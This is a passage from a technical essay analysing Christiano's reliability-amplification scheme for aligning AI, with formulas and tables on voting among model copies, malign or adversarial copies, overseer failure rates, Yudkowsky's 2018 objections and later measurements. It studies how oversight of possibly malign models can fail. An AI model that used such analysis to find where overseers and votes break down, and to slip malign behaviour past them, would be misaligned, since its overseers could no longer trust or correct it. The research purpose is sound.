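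If a bad copy sometimes beats two good ones, a vote cuts a small failure probability only by a roughly constant factor. Call this factor R. A capability step adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies failure by R′, which is at most about N. Suppose the builder uses k capability steps and v votes. Capability rises if

kΔ′ > vΔ,

and the failure probability falls if

v log R > k log R′.

The number of votes per capability step, v/k, therefore has to be below Δ′/Δ and above log R′/log R. A suitable mix exists exactly when the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to Christiano's condition:

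Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost to composition, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability restored by voting. Logarithms appear because the effects of successive steps multiply for failure probability but add for capability. The condition assumes R is above 1, since otherwise voting doesn't restore any reliability.

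The table applies it to ten-call steps, with R′ = 10, using the approximation R = 1/(3δ + 3ε), which follows from the failure formula for a vote of three.

| Recognition failure, δ | R at ε = 1% | Gain needed per capability step at ε = 1% | Gain needed as ε approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0.66Δ | approaches zero |
| 1% | 17 | 0.82Δ | 0.66Δ |
| 5% | 5.6 | 1.3Δ | 1.2Δ |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.1Δ | 1.9Δ |
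| 20% | 1.6 | 5.0Δ | 4.5Δ |
| 30% | 1.08 | 32Δ | 22Δ |

The same multiples give the number of votes needed per capability step to keep failure level. With perfect recognition, two votes for every three steps are about enough. At δ = 30%, a vote removes only 7% of failures, so it takes about 32 votes to undo one tenfold increase, and every one of them costs Δ. (The approximation is rough this close to the threshold. The exact formula gives 25Δ.)

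The number of votes needed grows without limit as δ approaches 32.3%, because 3δ + 3ε approaches 1 and log R approaches zero. Halving the remaining distance to the threshold roughly doubles the number of votes. A scheme that only just amplifies reliability will therefore almost certainly lose capability.

The last column shows why the superlinear case is much easier. With δ = 0, voting becomes more effective as the model becomes more reliable, until almost any gain in capability is enough. With δ = 10%, even a perfectly reliable starting model would lower the requirement only from 2.1Δ to 1.9Δ.

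#### Putting numbers on the gain and the cost

Δ and Δ′ need a common scale, such as the logarithm of the compute a single call would need to do equally well. Suppose each voter gets a sixth of a fixed budget, so Δ = log 6, and ten combined calls do as well as one call with ten times the compute, so Δ′ = log 10. The condition then becomes R > 6. At ε = 1%, δ can be up to 4.6%.

If the ten calls were worth only three times the compute of one, a vote would need to cut the failure rate by a factor of 43. That is impossible at ε = 1%, even with perfect recognition, because the model's initial failure rate would have to be below 0.78%. These numbers are only illustrative, but it seems that splitting tasks inefficiently can rule out an operating point as easily as poor voting can.

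Reducing R′ also relaxes the condition. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that combining n parts multiplies failure by at most n, or by at most n(1 − d) if a central checker catches a share d of errors. A checker that catches 80% of errors would lower R′ from 10 to 2, which would reduce the gain needed at δ = 10% from 2.1Δ to 0.63Δ. If it caught 90%, composition would no longer increase failure.

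If the builder can pay for extra calls, so that every voter still does a full-sized job, Δ falls to zero and any gain from composition is enough. The cost then appears as compute. Christiano's condition therefore also required the amplified system to be cheap enough to supply rewards during training. In 2017, he gave an example of what he would be happy with. Training for safety would add 10% to the cost, and the model would consult the overseer once in every 10,000 runs. Each consultation would cost as much as 1,000 runs. The total overhead would be

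10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%.

Three voters on each call would raise this to 40%, not counting communication time. Nine would raise it to 100%. The 243 copies that ten-call rounds need at δ = 20% would raise it to about 2,400%.

### Errors that each cycle adds

Both arguments so far treat the failure probability as something that can shrink indefinitely, although human error and imperfect training limit how low it can go. Let η be the chance that a cycle introduces a new failure that was not in any of the calls. With one vote per call, a cycle then turns ε into about

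N(3δε + 3ε²) + η.

This can settle at a stable level only if η is at most (1 − 3Nδ)²/(12N). The table gives the limits for ten-call cycles.

| Recognition failure, δ | Largest tolerable η | Floor if η = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.41% | 0.15% |
| 2% | 0.13% | 0.33% |
| 3% | 0.008% | none, failures keep rising |

When recognition is good, the floor is close to η, for the same reason that von Neumann's machines could not be more reliable than their final gate. When recognition is poor, each cycle amplifies much of what the previous one added.

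A person who combines the answers badly 1% of the time exceeds every limit in the table. With perfect recognition and a model that starts with a 0.1% failure probability, that probability would reach about 3% after ten cycles and exceed 10% after fourteen. Several people could combine the answers separately and then vote, which would lower η but require more work.

In practice, a model also does part of the person's job. Christiano and colleagues collected between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per task from the algorithm that stood in for the person, then trained a second model to imitate those decisions. That model produced most of the training data, so any mistake it learned entered every later round. The researchers moved on to harder problems once the main model matched at least 85% of the combined system's answers. The remaining errors were ordinary mistakes, which reduce the capability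 gain, Δ′, and may leave the risk of malign failure unchanged, whereas a malign error rate anywhere near 15% would be far too high.

The reliability step can add errors. Kim and colleagues compared agent teams and recorded failures that a single agent cannot have, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in debating teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams.

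A checker that tries to repair errors also breaks some good work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the condition for it to help:

(1 − p)cr > pfb.

Here p is the chance that a step is right, c the chance that the checker catches an error, and r the chance that it repairs an error it has caught. The checker flags a correct step with probability f and damages a correct step it has flagged with probability b. Suppose it catches 90% of errors and repairs 90% of those, but flags 5% of correct steps and damages 10% of those. If 1% of steps are wrong before checking, 0.69% are wrong afterward. Below a starting failure rate of about 0.61%, the checker introduces more errors than it repairs, because there are fewer errors to repair but almost as many false alarms. A fixed checking step can therefore help in the first few cycles and do harm later.

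### The exception for reinforcement learning

The compounding described so far depends on training by imitation. Christiano saw reinforcement learning as a partial exception, because a rare overseer failure barely shifts the average scores the model learns from.

Suppose a good action deserves a score of 0.9 and a bad one 0.2, and the overseer is adversarial 1% of the time. At worst, the good action's average score falls to 0.891 and the bad one's rises to 0.208. A learner that maximises the average score still picks the good action every time, whereas one that imitates the overseer would fail 1% of the time. In general, an overseer that fails with probability ε can reverse the order of two actions only if their true scores differ by less than ε/(1 − ε).

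| Overseer's failure probability | Example | Largest difference in true scores that it can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | One call | 0.01 |
| 9.6% | Ten calls that each fail 1% of the time | 0.11 |
| 63.4% | A hundred such calls | Any difference |

Even with reinforcement learning, therefore, the overseer's failure rate has to stay well below one half, which limits the number of unchecked calls it can combine. But this is far easier than keeping failures near zero, and the new model does not inherit the overseer's failure rate.

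Imperfect optimisation weakens this protection. If training leaves a 0.1% chance of a bad action in each call, a ten-call overseer in the next round fails about 1% of the time, which is harmless. If training leaves a 10% chance, the overseer fails about 65% of the time and can teach almost anything. In that case, reliability amplification would be necessary again.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer's failures are spread evenly over its judgments of each question. If the overseer always fails on the same 1% of questions, the learner will reliably learn the wrong answers to those. The scores of ordinary actions must also be far enough apart. If zero is reserved for a catastrophe and all normal tram budgets score between 0.99 and 1, a shift of 0.01 can change which budget scores highest. The learner will still avoid the catastrophe, but it may no longer be able to tell good budgets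 from mediocre ones.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised Christiano's wider plan in 2018. Christiano's answers to one difficulty often seemed to him to make another worse, and he could not see any "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". Several of his points apply directly to the quantities above, although his criticism was not about votes in particular.

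#### Good parts and a bad whole

Yudkowsky argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Good people could each operate part of a computer running a dangerous program without any of them understanding what the program does. Such a system can fail even when ε is zero. This kind of failure would add to η in every cycle, and better voting on the individual calls would not remove it.

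Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, meaning a search that works towards a goal nobody intended. His narrower argument for composition was that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, so he hoped to start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine the agents without introducing new pressures. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents can be combined safely, and that assumption needs its own support.

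#### Whether small parts can do hard work

Yudkowsky doubted that many agents with limited knowledge and one day each could invent an advanced mathematical method, such as Hessian-free optimisation for training neural networks. If they can't, Δ′ is zero beyond some level of difficulty, and the exchange condition fails however good the votes are. Christiano thought they could probably do things that he considered even harder. He saw this as a disagreement about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

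#### Imperfect imitation

The exchange about imitation concerns η most directly. Yudkowsky argued that perfectly imitating a person would require an extremely powerful AI, which would be dangerous to build. A less accurate imitation might lose the person's good intentions along with their skill. He wanted to know how quickly safety declines as the imitation becomes less accurate.

Christiano neither expected perfect imitation nor wanted to rely on it. He hoped that a more capable overseer could inspect the model's reasoning, and that other methods could find situations where the model was likely to behave badly. Imitation errors would then make the model less competent without making it malign. In the terms used here, distillation would lower Δ′ but add almost nothing to η. He wrote that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either such oversight or reliability proved impossible.

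#### How much safety may cost

Christiano had once described a scheme with a million separately trained predictors. Yudkowsky objected to a millionfold slowdown and suggested that something like twentyfold might be acceptable. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed", presumably because less careful developers would finish first. By that standard, nine voters per call would be acceptable in his 2017 example, where training would take about twice the resources of ordinary training, but the 243 voters needed at δ = 20% would not.

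Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had described real difficulties, but thought that other approaches to alignment faced most of them too. Yudkowsky remained interested in the work but did not think it succeeded as it stood. A year earlier, Christiano had given perhaps as high as a 50% chance that his basic strategy would eventually produce benign, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents.

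#### Settings that depend on one another

Yudkowsky's complaint about inconsistent settings applies to the exchange condition, because the builder can't choose its four quantities separately. Longer discussion, for example, might lower δ but also raises Δ, the capability cost of a vote. Suppose it cuts δ from 10% to 1%. At ε = 1%, the gain needed from each ten-call step then falls from 2.1 times Δ to 0.82 times Δ. The longer discussion is therefore worthwhile only if the new Δ is less than about 2.5 times the old one.

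More discussion may not lower δ for long. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives that useful criticism raises accuracy only logarithmically with the number of rounds, while the copies' answers become more alike, so accuracy can peak early and then decline. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found limited gains in majority accuracy after three rounds of debate, and more cases in which every agent agreed on a wrong answer. Over twelve rounds, groups of three came to behave as if they had fewer independent voters.

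Repeated votes may also reduce capability more than the condition assumes. The condition uses the same Δ each time, but Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. On a fixed budget, each extra voter reduces the amount of reasoning possible in each turn.

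### Attempts to measure the four quantities

No published experiment appears to have measured Δ, R, Δ′ and R′ on the same system. Christiano called his condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing" and said he would return to it in later posts. The closest later work measures some of these four quantities, or related ones.

Liu and colleagues give the closest theoretical counterpart, a condition for splitting a budget among voters. But their model has only one measure of performance, so it cannot show how much capability a builder gives up for reliability.

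Kim and colleagues come closest with real models. In teams whose members checked one another's work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average and by 31.4% on financial analysis. The average reduction would give an R of only 1.29, and a ten-call capability step would then have to add about nine times as much capability as the checking takes away. But these teams still failed about as many tasks as single agents did. The paper's error amplification factors can't serve as R′ either, because they estimate extra work, not how often tasks fail.

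Some evidence suggests that R′ can fall without a loss of capability. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) trained small models to keep errors from growing from one reasoning step to the next. Measured error growth was three to eight times lower than with other training methods, while accuracy rose by an average of 3.5% on seven sets of graph and state-tracking problems, and by 8.2% on problems slightly longer than those in training. These results concern errors inside a single model, so they may not carry over to separate calls.

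Most of these experiments report success rates, which don't separate reliability from capability as Christiano wanted to. If success on financial analysis rises from 34.9% to 63.1%, the team may be solving problems that a single agent never could, or it may be failing less often on problems that the agent could already solve. To distinguish these, an experimenter would have to run each problem many times, replace a known share of copies with adversarial ones, and measure both failures and the hardest solvable problems before and after each step. Christiano and colleagues' 2018 tasks would be a natural place to start, because their difficulty is adjustable and a program can check every answer.
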